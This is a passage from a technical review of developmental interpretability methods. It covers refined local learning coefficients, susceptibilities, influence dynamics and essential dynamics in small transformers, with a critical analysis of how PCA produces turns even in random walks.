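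Until about LM3, these curves resembled the ordinary ones. Then the curves of the layer-0 multigram heads began to fall, while those of the layer-1 multigram heads kept rising until LM5. The fall was surprising because ablation indicated that the layer-0 multigram heads helped predict multigrams throughout training, rather than changing function as the previous-token heads did. Wang and colleagues therefore guessed that these heads were ceasing to predict simple multigrams and instead supplying layer 1 with information for predicting more complicated ones.

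They tested this in several ways. At step 8,500, ablating head 0:7 mainly hurt the prediction of words like "transformation". By the end of training, it hurt bracket closing, which head 1:5 also specializes in. The handling of phrases ending in "ago", such as "years ago", had moved from head 0:0 to head 1:0. They then removed the layer-0 multigram heads' contribution to 1:5 while leaving their other effects in place. Late in training, this made the network worse at closing nested brackets but had little effect on simple parentheses. They also computed from the weights alone how strongly each layer-1 head reads what each layer-0 head writes. Among the multigram heads, this *composition score* fell in LM2 and rose in LM4.

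None of these checks uses SGLD, so together they are good evidence that the circuit exists. They are less precise about when it began to form. The LLC curves diverge in LM3, but the composition scores rise only in LM4.

### Whether the turns match the whole-network boundaries

Changing only the data left the whole-network boundaries roughly where they were. Wang and colleagues computed whole-network curves on thirteen data sets, including children's stories, physics abstracts, French and Python. Except on code, the curves looked like vertically shifted copies of the original. But the fall during LM3 ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000 on some data sets, instead of 6,500 to 8,500, and flattened out on others. The researchers attribute these changes mostly to a slightly higher $n\beta$ than in the original study. But every data set got the same $n\beta$, so that alone cannot explain why the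 changes differed between data sets.

The curves for single components depart further from the global list of stages. The two induction heads peak thousands of steps apart, and the multigram heads in the two layers move in opposite directions throughout LM4. The strongest evidence comes from repeat runs with new random seeds. In some of them the whole-network LLC never fell, so those runs have no LM3 by the original criterion. Yet in every run the curves of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2, so the same kind of change took place inside the network even when the whole-network curve did not show it.

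A boundary is therefore specific to a component and a kind of data as well as to a training step. The list from LM1 to LM5 summarizes the turns that were large enough, and aligned enough, to remain visible after averaging over the network and its data. It is still useful because the curves of many components turn near the same steps. A separate list for every head and data set would add detail, but 16 heads and 13 data sets give 208 curves, and a researcher can find a turn near almost any step among that many.

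Components can also change together because of a trend that affects the entire network, as Ji and colleagues found in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. For each of its 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, they measured how sharply the predictions respond to small changes in the component's parameters, and how much removing the component affects bracket matching. Changes in these two quantities between checkpoints had a median rank correlation of 0.51, but most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the model. Researchers should therefore check whether the curves for other heads turn at the same time before attributing a turn to one head.

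### Susceptibilities over training

A data-refined LLC needs a new round of sampling for every data set. Researchers can avoid this with *susceptibilities*, which measure how a component's LLC would respond to a slight change in the data. For component $C$ and a token $y$ in context $x$, the susceptibility is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\big],$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in overall loss when only $C$ is perturbed, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that one token, and $L$ is the overall loss. The covariance is taken over SGLD samples. A negative value means that perturbations of $C$ that hurt the network in general hurt this token even more, which suggests that $C$ helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that $C$ works against it. Up to a constant factor, $\chi^C_{xy}$ approximates the change in the weight-refined LLC of $C$ per unit of probability added to $y$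 after $x$.

*Embryology of a Language Model* tracks susceptibilities through the training of the same two-layer model, averaged within each of eight kinds of token. The average for spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, begins to fall at around step 1,000, close to the whole-network boundary at step 900. The average for induction patterns rises slowly from about step 2,000, well inside LM2, and then quickly from some time before step 10,000. The composition scores between the previous-token and induction heads also rise from about step 2,000, and their slope changes sharply near the boundary at step 8,500. The induction circuit evidently began to form thousands of steps before LM4 began.

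The same work revealed a structure that the five stages had not. By step 9,000, the susceptibilities of some spacing tokens, mostly spaces that followed other spaces, had separated from those of all other tokens. The network seems to have learned to count these spaces, though nobody has worked out how. The separation is visible in two-dimensional maps of the susceptibilities, which look similar across four training runs. But the researchers chose the steps for these maps (900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900) to match the known stages, so the maps are not independent evidence for the stage boundaries.

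Later work has examined what susceptibilities detect more than when the network changes. *Patterning* (2026) describes experiments that reweight the training data to stunt the spacing structure, or to grow a similar one for delimiters such as brackets. The reweighting applies from the start of training, so these experiments can't show when the network is sensitive to it. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) sorts tokens by their susceptibilities at a trained checkpoint and does not track them over time.

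In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tracked susceptibilities during training in a network that learns to predict the motion of colliding grains. They chose a physical quantity $\psi(x)$ that can be computed from the state $x$ of the grains, and weighted each state by $e^{h\psi(x)}$. The susceptibility measures how the network responds as $h$ moves away from zero. It changed sign when the network became able to handle collisions. This ties a boundary to one ability and one property of the data, though so far the evidence for the link is that the two changes happened at the same time.

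### Influence between training examples

An *influence function* measures how giving one training example more weight would change the loss on another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* uses a Bayesian version, $-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)$, which can be estimated from SGLD samples at any checkpoint. A negative value means more weight on example $i$ would lower the loss on example $j$.

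Its theory predicts a peak at a phase transition. Suppose the Bayesian posterior is split between two solutions, with probabilities $\pi$ and $1-\pi$. The covariance then contains the extra term

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two solutions' average losses on example $i$. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 for a split of 90 to 10, and zero once one solution has taken over. Influence should therefore spike midway through a transition, most of all for the examples on which the solutions disagree, and it may change sign. One doubt is whether the estimates can capture this term. The chains in the language model experiments took 200 steps under a strong pull toward the checkpoint, so they may never have reached a second solution, and an observed peak could have another cause.

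In a small linear network, influence did identify when an example mattered most. The network learned about eight living things, first separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then finer groups. Extra weight on "dog" helped with "sparrow" during the first step and hurt during the second. The researchers then retrained the network many times, leaving out "dog" for 100 passes through the data at a different point each time. The omission affected "cat" most near pass 6,000, where the measured influence also peaked. The critical time for "sparrow" came earlier, so even in this small network the date of a transition depends on which examples one measures.

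For text, the researchers used the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They trained a new copy and saved it every 100 steps because the public checkpoints were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The correlation between losses on repeated tokens rose sharply as induction heads formed, slightly after a direct score of the heads' behavior had started to rise. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores an example by how far its update moves the parameters toward their final values. Literary text has more influence early in training and scientific text has more later. These scores show an order of learning but do not locate stage boundaries.

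The best evidence on timing comes from *Influence Dynamics*, which trained several copies of a 3-million-parameter transformer from the same starting parameters, on the same data in the same order. It quadrupled the weight of induction patterns for 500 steps, at a different time in each copy. Without any intervention, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight during the first 1,500 steps delayed them or kept stable ones from forming, and from step 2,000 to 2,500 it made little difference. Starting at step 4,000 or 5,000, it made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. Only the timing differed between copies, so it must have caused the different outcomes, at least for this initialization. The effect switched from harmful to helpful somewhere between steps 2,500 and 4,000, thousands of steps before the heads would have formed without intervention.

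## Essential dynamics: the path through function space

Each checkpoint computes a function from inputs to outputs, so a training run traces a path through the space of such functions. Researchers who use *essential dynamics* look for turns in this path, which they think may mark changes in the kind of learning.

The term "essential dynamics" comes from molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving atoms. Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen introduced it in *Essential Dynamics of Proteins* (1993), which applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the motion of simulated proteins. PCA finds the few directions in which a cloud of data varies most. In a protein, each of these directions is a coordinated movement of many atoms, and a handful of them can capture the important motion. Neuroscientists have since used the method on recordings of many neurons. Olsson and colleagues brought it to transformers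 in their work on induction heads, where they found a sharp turn in the paths of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Hoogland and colleagues tried to develop such observations into a method for finding stage boundaries.

### From outputs to a curve

The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a fixed set of inputs.
2. Run every checkpoint on these inputs and write all its outputs as one long vector. With $n$ inputs and $m$ output numbers for each, the vector has $mn$ entries.
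3. Put the vectors side by side in a matrix, with one column per checkpoint.
4. Apply PCA to the matrix. The first principal component is the direction in which the columns vary most. The second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.
5. Keep the top three components, and record each checkpoint's coordinate along each of them, its *PC score*.
6. Smooth each score over training, then plot the scores in pairs: first against second, first against third, and second against third.

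Suppose a network outputs one number for each of two inputs, and its outputs at three checkpoints are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). All the variation lies along the diagonal, so the first component is the diagonal direction. Measured from the average output, the checkpoints' scores on this component are −1.41, 0 and 1.41, and their scores on the second component are all zero.

The top three components do not capture all of a real path. They account for 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance in the language model and 65%, 8% and 5% in the regression transformer, a total of 78% in both cases. The plots therefore omit 22% of the variance and would not show a turn that occurs only in the other components.

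### Circles, vertices and cusps

Hoogland and colleagues use terms from the geometry of curves to define a turn precisely. If you were driving a car along one of the plotted curves and locked the steering wheel, the car would go around in a circle. This is the *osculating circle*, which best fits the curve at the point where the wheel locked. It is small where the bend is tight and large where the curve is nearly straight.

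Each point on the curve has its own osculating circle, and the centers of these circles trace a second curve, the *evolute*. On most stretches, the center moves steadily as the point moves along the original curve. But where a bend stops tightening and begins to ease, the center stops and reverses, leaving a sharp point in the evolute. The matching point on the original curve is a *vertex*. Near a vertex, the curve stays close to a single circle for unusually long, so when the osculating circle is drawn for every checkpoint, many of the circles nearly overlap there and form a visible ring.

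Take the curve $(t,\,1-t^2)$, an upside-down parabola with its top at (0, 1). Its squared distance from the point (0, ½) is

$$t^2+\left(\tfrac12-t^2\right)^2=\tfrac14+t^4.$$

The terms in $t^2$ cancel, so near $t=0$ the curve barely departs from the circle of radius ½ around that point. The *order of contact* is the lowest power of $t$ in the departure, here four. For comparison, the squared distance from the origin is $1-t^2+t^4$. The curve also touches the circle of radius 1 around the origin, but only to second order. A vertex is a point where the order of contact with some circle is at least four. (In one place the paper prints the center as (0, 1), a slip that its own calculation corrects.)

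The evolute of this parabola is $(-4t^3,\ \tfrac12-3t^2)$. Between $t=-0.1$ and $t=0.1$, the center of curvature rises from a height of 0.47 to 0.5 and drops back. Between $t=0.9$ and $t=1.1$, it travels about 2.7.

The path can also have a *cusp*, a sharp point where it stops and then continues in a new direction. For example, the curve $(t^2, t^3)$ reaches the origin from the right, stops, and leaves to the right again. Its squared distance from the origin is $t^4+t^6$, so here too it has fourth-order contact with a circle, one of radius zero. The researchers therefore treat a cusp as an extreme case of a vertex. Their formal definition of a cusp also requires zero acceleration. This curve's acceleration at the origin is not zero, but fourth-order contact needs only zero velocity.

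### From turns to forms

A single turn in a single plot means little, because even a random walk produces smooth turns in plots like these. Hoogland and colleagues therefore interpret only a *form*, which requires a turn in all three plots at once. A form consists of a training step $t_0$ and a point $Q=(q_1,q_2,q_3)$. At step $t_0$, every plot must show either a vertex whose osculating circle is centered on the matching two coordinates of $Q$, or a cusp at those coordinates. Since each principal component is a list of outputs, $Q$ corresponds to a function, though the network may never compute it. The idea is that the network's path circles this function for a while, or turns sharply when it gets there.

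Taken literally, this definition asks for too much. Write $\gamma_k(t)$ for the $k$-th PC score. The condition on the three plots implies, for each score separately, that at $t_0$

$$(\gamma_k-q_k)\,\gamma_k'=0 \quad\text{and}\quad (\gamma_k')^2+(\gamma_k-q_k)\,\gamma_k''=0.$$

The first equation makes $\gamma_k'$ zero if $\gamma_k$ differs from $q_k$, and the second makes it zero if they are equal. An exact form would therefore require all three scores to stop changing at the same moment, so the path would be stationary rather than circling.

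Hoogland and colleagues derive both equations but check only the first, which requires a score to equal the form's coordinate but allows it to keep changing. The agreement is fair. At the language model's first form, the first score is 109 and the coordinate is 99. At its second, the first two scores are −31 and 33, and the coordinates are −21 and 33. In the regression transformer, the pairs of score and coordinate are 45 and 45, 64 and 61, and 68 and 63. But none of these scores was near a peak or trough, so they fail the second equation.

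The appendix to their paper also gives a looser definition, in which the path needs fourth-order contact with a sphere in the three-dimensional space of scores. This definition is too weak, because fourth-order contact, though special in a plane, is normal in space. The condition amounts to three linear equations for the three coordinates of the sphere's center, which have a solution at almost every point of a curve that twists through three dimensions.

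The researchers used an intermediate criterion, looking for sharp points in the evolutes at roughly the same step and with roughly compatible centers. This can still be useful, but it requires judgment about what counts as "roughly."

They also plotted the squared distance between each checkpoint's outputs and the form, without smoothing. If training circles the form, this distance should stay nearly constant for a while, and the curves do have flat bottoms. The flat stretch gives each form an *influence range*, a period instead of a single date. These plots are a useful check on the smoothing, although the form's position still comes from the smoothed curve.

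### A heuristic that runs out

Why would training circle a function it never computes? Hoogland and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose that on some set of inputs $J$ there is a *heuristic* $f_\alpha$, an imperfect answer that the network can learn quickly. If the loss is the squared distance from the correct answers $f^*$, its gradient splits into three parts. One reduces the distance to the heuristic on $J$,

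$$E=\sum_{x\in J}\lVert f_w(x)-f_\alpha(x)\rVert^2.$$

Another reduces the error on all the other inputs,

$$S=\sum_{x\notin J}\lVert f_w(x)-f^*(x)\rVert^2.$$

The remainder comes from the difference between the heuristic and the correct answers on $J$. In the model, this remainder is assumed to be small because the network can move toward the heuristic much faster than it can learn to correct the heuristic's errors.

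Training then exhausts what it can gain from the heuristic first, so the distance $E$ reaches a minimum while $S$ continues to fall slowly. Suppose that near $t=3$ we have $E=1+(t-3)^4/100$ and $S=5-t/2$. At $t=3$, $E$ is momentarily flat, but $E+S$ is still falling at a rate of ½. The total loss and the network's parameters both keep changing. The minimum is therefore invisible in the loss curve, but it appears in the distance to the heuristic as the flat bottom of a form.

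This model makes concrete the researchers' working hypothesis that a stage boundary is a critical point for only part of the data. It shows that a boundary could exist without a plateau in the loss, but not that such boundaries should be common, because the fourth-order contact comes from an extra assumption. An ordinary minimum of $E$ is quadratic, which gives contact of order two and no form. The model also describes only the outputs on $J$, whereas the principal components mix all the inputs. It relies on squared error, so it fits the regression transformer better than the language model, whose loss is not a squared distance between outputs.

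### How well the dates match

Hoogland and colleagues used plateaus in the LLC curve to place the boundaries, and counted a nearby form only as supporting evidence. The boundaries were at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 for the language model and 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 for the regression transformer. The regression transformer's boundaries divide its training into stages LR1 to LR5, and its LLC falls during LR3 and LR4. They found two forms in the language model and four in one run of the regression transformer.

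| Model | Form at step | Influence range | Paired LLC boundary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7,000 | 6,500–10,000 | 6,500 | +500 (8%) |
| Language | 17,700 | 17,500–25,000 | 17,000 | +700 (4%) |
| Regression | 2,500 | 1,800–2,600 | 1,000 | +1,500 (150%) |
| Regression | 34,500 | 30,000–40,000 | 40,000 | −5,500 (14%) |
| Regression | 106,100 | 90,000–125,000 | 126,000 | −19,900 (16%) |
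| Regression | 168,900 | 150,000–190,000 | none | |

The language model's matches are close. Two steps picked at random from the first 30,000 would each have a 19% chance of falling within 700 steps of one of the four boundaries, and both would do so about 3.5% of the time. This is suggestive, but two forms are a small sample, and the search was not blind to the stages. For example, the researchers did not analyze the stretch they call LM5, although the second form falls 700 steps into it. The boundaries at 900 and 8,500 have no form of their own. The boundary at 8,500 lies inside the influence range of the form at 7,000, so essential dynamics does not separate the start of LM3 from its end.

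The regression matches are weaker. The form at step 2,500 comes at 2.5 times the step of its boundary, well into the next stage. It is also the only form for which the paper gives no coordinates or distance curve. If a factor of 2.5 counted as a match, every step after 16,000 would match some boundary. With a tolerance of 16%, the next two forms would still match, but this one would not. The gap of 5,500 steps at the second regression boundary is about as long as the interval between the evenly spaced checkpoints, so it may not mean much, but the gap of 19,900 steps at the third is several intervals long.

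The last form, at step 168,900, is about 43,000 steps from the nearest boundary and 151,000 from the end of its stage. The researchers suggest that it marks a substage within LR4 and don't claim it as support for a boundary. They base this suggestion on a looser criterion for plateaus in the LLC curve, which gives a candidate boundary at step 220,000, but that is still 51,000 steps away. The looser criterion also doubles the number of boundaries from four to eight, so any form is more likely to fall near one.

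The order of events is also inconsistent. In the language model, both forms come just after their boundaries, and their influence ranges begin there. In the regression transformer, the forms at 34,500 and 106,100 come before their boundaries, and their influence ranges end there. If a form marks the moment when a heuristic runs out, it is unclear why the LLC levels off before that moment in one network and after it in the other. So the forms support the broad outline of the stages but don't determine the exact step at which a stage ends.

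### What the language-model forms contain

A form is a point in function space, so researchers can inspect the outputs it represents. Hoogland and colleagues did this for the language model's two forms by looking at the positions in a set of texts where each form's outputs were most extreme.

The form at step 7,000 has its highest values mostly where the next token begins with a space and so starts a new word. For example, "of" gets a high value in "of the". The lowest values are mostly where the next token continues a word, as within "plaintiff", which the tokenizer splits into several pieces. The researchers summarize the form as a rule of thumb for keeping words short. A network moving toward it would more often predict that the current word is over.

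This interpretation fits the neighboring stages only loosely. In LM2, which ends at step 6,500, the network learns common sequences of three or four tokens, including the pieces of words like "Linux" and "Python", so it is learning to continue words. The researchers answer that the rest of the gradient promotes these continuations for separate reasons, which is possible but hard to test. The form also adds little to the first principal component. The form's coordinates are 99, −5 and 14, so 98% of its squared length lies along that component, and the two look alike in the researchers' comparison. Anyone interpreting the first component would have reached the same description without drawing any circles.

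The form at 17,700 is more informative. Its coordinates are −21, 33 and 30, so all three components contribute substantially. Many of its highest values fall on induction patterns, such as a passage about a mission to Europa in which the moon's name appears again 56 tokens later. The lowest values are harder to explain. The first five that the researchers examined were all runs of the symbol that software displays in place of an unreadable character.

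Induction heads develop during LM4, which ends at step 17,000, so the content and timing of this form both agree with what is known about the network. This agreement is the best single piece of evidence for forms in either network. However, the test was not blind, because the researchers already knew that the network learned induction around that time. They also did not test whether the form influenced training, and they do not interpret any of the regression transformer's forms.

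### The method drops out of the 2025 revision

Hoogland and colleagues presented essential dynamics as one of two main methods in the first version of their paper, but left it out of the 2025 revision. The revision places the boundaries with the LLC alone and compares them with measurements of behavior and internal structure. Forms do not appear in the main text or among the appendix topics. The related-work section now cites a warning that loss landscapes are difficult to study with dimensionality-reduction tools.

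The boundaries did not move, since they had never depended on the forms. But anyone who wants to use forms as independent support for the five stages has to rely on the 2024 version, and its authors no longer make that argument. A different experiment still used PCA on training paths, but without forms.

### Many runs in one picture

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained 24 transformers on the regression task, varying the number of rules in the data. The regression transformer described earlier saw a freshly drawn rule $\mathbf t$ in every sequence. Here, each network saw rules from a fixed list of $M$, except one, which had unlimited rules. The *task diversity* $M$ ranged from 1 to 32,768. The networks had 2.65 million parameters, and each rule had eight numbers instead of four.

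A network can solve this task in two ways. It can memorize the list and work out which rule applies. The best predictor of this kind estimates the rule as a weighted average,

$$\hat{\mathbf t}=\frac{\sum_m e^{-R_m/2\sigma^2}\,\mathbf t_m}{\sum_m e^{-R_m/2\sigma^2}},$$

where $R_m$ is the total squared error of rule $m$ on the pairs seen so far. With the noise variance $\sigma^2=0.125$, a rule whose squared error is larger by 1 gets only $e^{-4}$, or about 1/55, of the weight. After a few pairs, one rule usually dominates.

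Alternatively, the network can ignore the list and fit a rule to the pairs by *ridge regression*,

$$\hat{\mathbf t}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the earlier inputs and answers. This is ordinary least squares with a slight pull toward zero, and it works for rules that are not on the list. The memorizing predictor is the best possible one for any finite list, but its advantage shrinks as the list grows.

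Carroll and colleagues compared the networks using *joint trajectory PCA*. They nested the lists so that every list included the first rule, and generated 512 test sequences from that rule. With 16 predictions per sequence, each checkpoint gave a vector of 8,192 numbers. They stacked the vectors from all 2,203 checkpoints of all 24 networks into one matrix and applied PCA once, so every path appears on the same axes. They then projected the two ideal predictors, which were not included in the PCA, onto these axes.

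These reference points are the main advance over forms. Hoogland and colleagues used the shape of the training path to infer the point it circles. Ridge regression, by contrast, has a formula, and its position does not depend on how any network was trained.

### Passing near ridge regression

The first component tracked general progress, with scores that moved with the loss on the test rule. The second largely separated ridge regression from the memorizing predictors, even though the PCA's input did not include that distinction.

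Networks with up to 128 rules ended close to the memorizing predictor, and networks with 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. Those with 182 and 256 ended in between. With very few rules, the path went straight to memorization. With 16 to 128 rules, it first bent toward ridge regression, more strongly as the number of rules increased, and only later turned toward memorization.

Carroll and colleagues confirmed the detour by measuring each checkpoint's loss on rules outside the lists, where memorization is useless. In the networks that made the detour, this loss first fell toward the level of ridge regression and then rose again, a pattern that Panwar and colleagues had reported in 2024. The loss was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 rules, at 9,200 with 64 and at 14,700 with 128, about the same steps as the turns in the second component. All the networks had the same starting parameters,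 learning-rate schedule and checkpoint steps, so none of these can explain why the turn came later with more rules.

The researchers also measured the distance between the networks' predictions and those of the two ideal predictors directly, without projecting onto any components. This matters because the plotted plane holds only 27.5% of the variance, and two points that look close in the plane can be far apart in the full space. They also checked which predictions produce the second component and found that the third, fourth and fifth in each sequence contributed most. These predictions are based on few examples, so they depend heavily on whether the network has learned the list.

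Carroll and colleagues say they consider the turn meaningful only because the loss on new rules confirms it. They also define the critical step as the one where that loss is lowest. So PCA revealed the detour and displayed it for 24 networks at once, but the dates came from an ordinary loss on well-chosen data.

### The link to loss and the LLC

To explain the detour, Carroll and colleagues turn to the free energy formula. Ridge regression has a higher loss on the training rules, but with a long list it should also have a lower LLC, because the network does not have to store the rules. Bayesian learning would then prefer ridge regression at first and switch to memorization once

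$$\frac{n}{\log n}>\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell},$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the extra LLC that memorization costs and $\Delta\ell$ is the loss that it saves. For illustration, suppose memorization costs 20 in LLC. If it saves 0.01 in loss, the switch comes at about 19,800 examples. If it saves 0.001, the switch comes at about 248,000. A longer list should reduce the saving and raise the cost, both of which postpone the switch. With a very short list, memorization wins on both counts and there is no detour.

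The measurements at the end of training broadly agree with the theory. The difference in loss between the two ideal predictors shrinks as $M$ grows. The estimated LLC of the memorizing networks rises with $M$ and overtakes that of the ridge-like networks near the list length where the detour first appears. Above 32 rules it stops rising, which the theory does not predict. The researchers suspect that these networks memorize their lists only partially. Some estimates are also unreliable, because the sampling chains had not fully settled for the final checkpoints of networks with short lists, the ones that represent memorization.

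A larger discrepancy appears at the other end. In theory, networks should eventually memorize any finite list, but those with 362 or more rules stayed near ridge regression until training stopped at step 150,000. They may have lacked the capacity to memorize that many rules, needed more training, or lost some of their ability to change. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations. For now, the free energy account predicts the order of the two solutions and the direction in which the switch moves, but not whether a given network will make the switch.

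The LLC curves over training are the most instructive part of the study for locating boundaries. In some networks with fairly short lists, the LLC rises sharply at about the step where the loss on new rules is lowest, as one would expect if a simple solution were giving way to a complex one. In networks with longer lists, the spike is faint or absent, although the path still turns. The LLC is falling in all the networks at that time, possibly because many internal weights are shrinking to zero, as they did in Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer. This general decline may hide the rise. Someone looking only at the whole-network LLC curve could easily miss the change, which is visible in the outputs.

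### Tracing output changes back to the parameters

Essential dynamics describes how outputs change but not which parameter changes are responsible. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) takes the difference between each pair of successive checkpoints and decomposes all these parameter updates into *modes*, directions in which many parameters move together. It then calculates how a small step along each mode would change the outputs at each checkpoint, so the same mode can have one effect early in training and another later.

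A few modes were often enough to reproduce the change in a network's outputs. In 15 small networks that learned a sine curve, the ten leading modes reproduced the accumulated change after 20,000 passes through the data with an average $R^2$ of 0.998. When Honarvar calculated each mode's effect only once, at the start of training, the reconstruction grew steadily worse. The modes that changed the outputs most were not always those with the most parameter movement.

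Honarvar also intervened on the modes, which nobody has done with forms. In small transformers learning an induction task, suppressing the leading modes during training reduced accuracy on new sequences, while suppressing other directions of matched size did not, so the leading modes evidently mattered for learning. But like principal components, the modes depend on which checkpoints the researcher saved and can be computed only after training.

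## Telling real turns from PCA artifacts

In their 2025 revision, Hoogland and colleagues cite a warning about dimensionality reduction that applies to forms. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that PCA produces smooth curves with regular turns from a random walk with many more dimensions than steps, even though such a walk has no stages. Researchers therefore need to know which turns PCA would have produced anyway before they interpret a turn in a training path.

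### What PCA does to a random walk

Suppose a walk takes $n$ steps, each a random vector with mean zero and average squared length 1. In a space with far more than $n$ dimensions, any two steps are nearly perpendicular, so by the Pythagorean theorem the squared distance between the positions at steps $s$ and $t$ is close to $|s-t|$. Since PCA scores depend only on the distances between points, nearly every such walk gives the same plot.

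The inner product of two positions is the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of $s$ and $t$. If we treat time as continuous, each PC score $u$ satisfies, apart from a constant that centering removes,

$$\int_0^n \min(s,t)\,u(t)\,dt=\lambda\,u(s),$$

where $\lambda$ measures the variance along that component. Differentiating twice gives $\lambda u''=-u$, with a slope of zero at both ends. The solutions are

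$$u_k(t)=\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first score falls steadily from peak to trough. The second falls and rises, and the third falls, rises and falls. Plotting two of these waves against each other gives a *Lissajous curve*. The first and second give a parabola with a single turn, halfway through the walk.

The sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is $\pi^2/6$, so the total variance is $n^2/6$ and component $k$ has the share

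$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

This gives 61%, 15% and 7% for the top three components. The published derivation mistakenly divides by $n(n+1)/2$, the total squared distance from the walk's starting point, instead of the total squared distance from its mean. That would give shares of $2/(\pi^2k^2)$, which add up to a third. The final formula is still right because Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then require the shares to sum to 1.

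They simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the formulas very closely. The formulas hold for almost any distribution of steps with mean zero, as long as the steps spread over many more directions than there are steps. Adding momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous one, doesn't change the shares in the limit of a long walk.

### Steady learning looks the same

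In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that smooth signals also produce waves, even without randomness. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), a commentary on that work, Dyer and Kording explain that this happens when signals vary smoothly in time or space, or when the same brief signal occurs at shifted times. They warn that very different data sets can have similar principal components.

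This could mislead someone studying training. Imagine a network with 1,000 outputs that learns one output per step, each switching permanently from 0 to 1. Any two checkpoints have in common all the outputs learned by the earlier one. The number in common is again the smaller of the two step numbers, so PCA gives the same cosines and the same shares as for the random walk. The second score turns at step 500, even though the only thing special about that step is that the network has learned half the outputs.

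PCA plots of real training runs can also resemble those of a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps and applied PCA to its parameters. The plots from the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component held more of the variance. The network was still learning, and it reached a validation accuracy of 71%. So the resemblance doesn't show that nothing happened during training, but it removes a reason for treating the turns as special.

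### Comparing the variance shares

| | First component | Second | Third | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% | 17% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% | 22% |
| Regression transformer | 65% | 8% | 5% | 22% |

The language model's shares are very close to those of the random walk. Hoogland and colleagues also use a random walk as a comparison for the model's positional embeddings, the vectors that encode where in the text a token stands. These embeddings trace Lissajous curves too, but by step 6,400 their first component holds 94.2% of the variance, compared with about 61% for a random walk. The researchers infer from this difference that the embeddings lie roughly along a line, possibly a curved one. The first component of the same model's training path holds 56%, which is much closer to the random walk's share.

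The regression transformer fits a random walk less well. Its first component has about eight times the variance of its second, compared with four times in a random walk. A steady drift in one direction could explain this ratio but not the next one. Drift adds variance to the first component and leaves the others much like those of a random walk, so the second should have 2.25 times the variance of the third. The reported ratio is 1.6, and rounding could raise it to 1.9 at most. Something else must have made the variances of the later components more equal, perhaps noise around a solution the network had nearly reached. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein saw this kind of flattening in a linear image classifier.

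None of this shows whether a particular turn is real, because the three percentages summarize the whole run. A path could match them and still make one meaningful turn.

### What a random walk does at its midpoint

Hoogland and colleagues knew of these results and wrote that Lissajous curves should be "the null hypothesis." Their main defense is that a form, unlike an ordinary turn, must appear in all three plots at once. The artificial curve $(\cos x,\cos 2x,\cos 3x)$, for $x$ from 0 to $\pi$, is a good test of it.

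At the midpoint, write $x=\pi/2+s$. The curve becomes

$$(-\sin s,\ -\cos 2s,\ \sin 3s).$$

Replacing $s$ with $-s$ reverses the sign of the first and third coordinates but not the second. The plots of first against second and second against third are therefore mirror-symmetric about the midpoint. Their curvature must reach a maximum or minimum there, which makes the midpoint a vertex in both. In the plot of first against third, both coordinates change sign, so the curve bends in opposite directions before and after the midpoint. The midpoint is then an *inflection*, where the curvature is zero and there is no finite osculating circle.

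| Plot | At the midpoint | Circle's center, equal wave heights | Circle's center, heights of a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | vertex | (0, −0.75) | (0, 0) |
| Second and third | vertex | (1.25, 0) | (0, 0) |
| First and third | inflection | none | none |

If the waves have equal heights, the second coordinate of the center is −0.75 for one circle and 1.25 for the other. But a random walk's waves have heights in the ratio 1 to 1/2 to 1/3, which puts both centers exactly at the origin. Finding two vertices at the same step, with circles centered on the same point, would therefore show nothing beyond what a random walk produces.

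The third plot distinguishes real turns from PCA artifacts. For an ideal random walk, the plot of the first principal component against the second is a parabola, which has only one vertex, so no other step between the ends of the walk can be a form. An ideal random walk therefore has no forms between its ends, and a path with a genuine form there is not an ideal random walk.

The regression transformer is the best example. Near step 34,500, Hoogland and colleagues report a cusp in the plot of the first score against the second, and vertices in the other two plots. Both scores stop changing at a cusp, whereas the first score of an ideal random walk keeps falling until the end. This is evidence against the simplest null hypothesis, but it is weaker than three separate confirmations because all three plots come from the same three scores and the researchers accepted vertices that only roughly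 agreed in time and position.

### Waves in only part of the run

Hoogland and colleagues also point out that many of their PC scores look like waves during only part of training. They plot these scores beside those of a simulated random walk (5,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions), which look like waves throughout.

That comparison is too easy, because a network's step size changes during training. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced and the typical step size $\sigma$ varies slowly, the equation for the scores becomes approximately $\lambda u''=-\sigma^2u$. The scores of a random walk that slows down will therefore oscillate quickly while the steps are large and flatten out as the steps shrink, even though the kind of movement hasn't changed.

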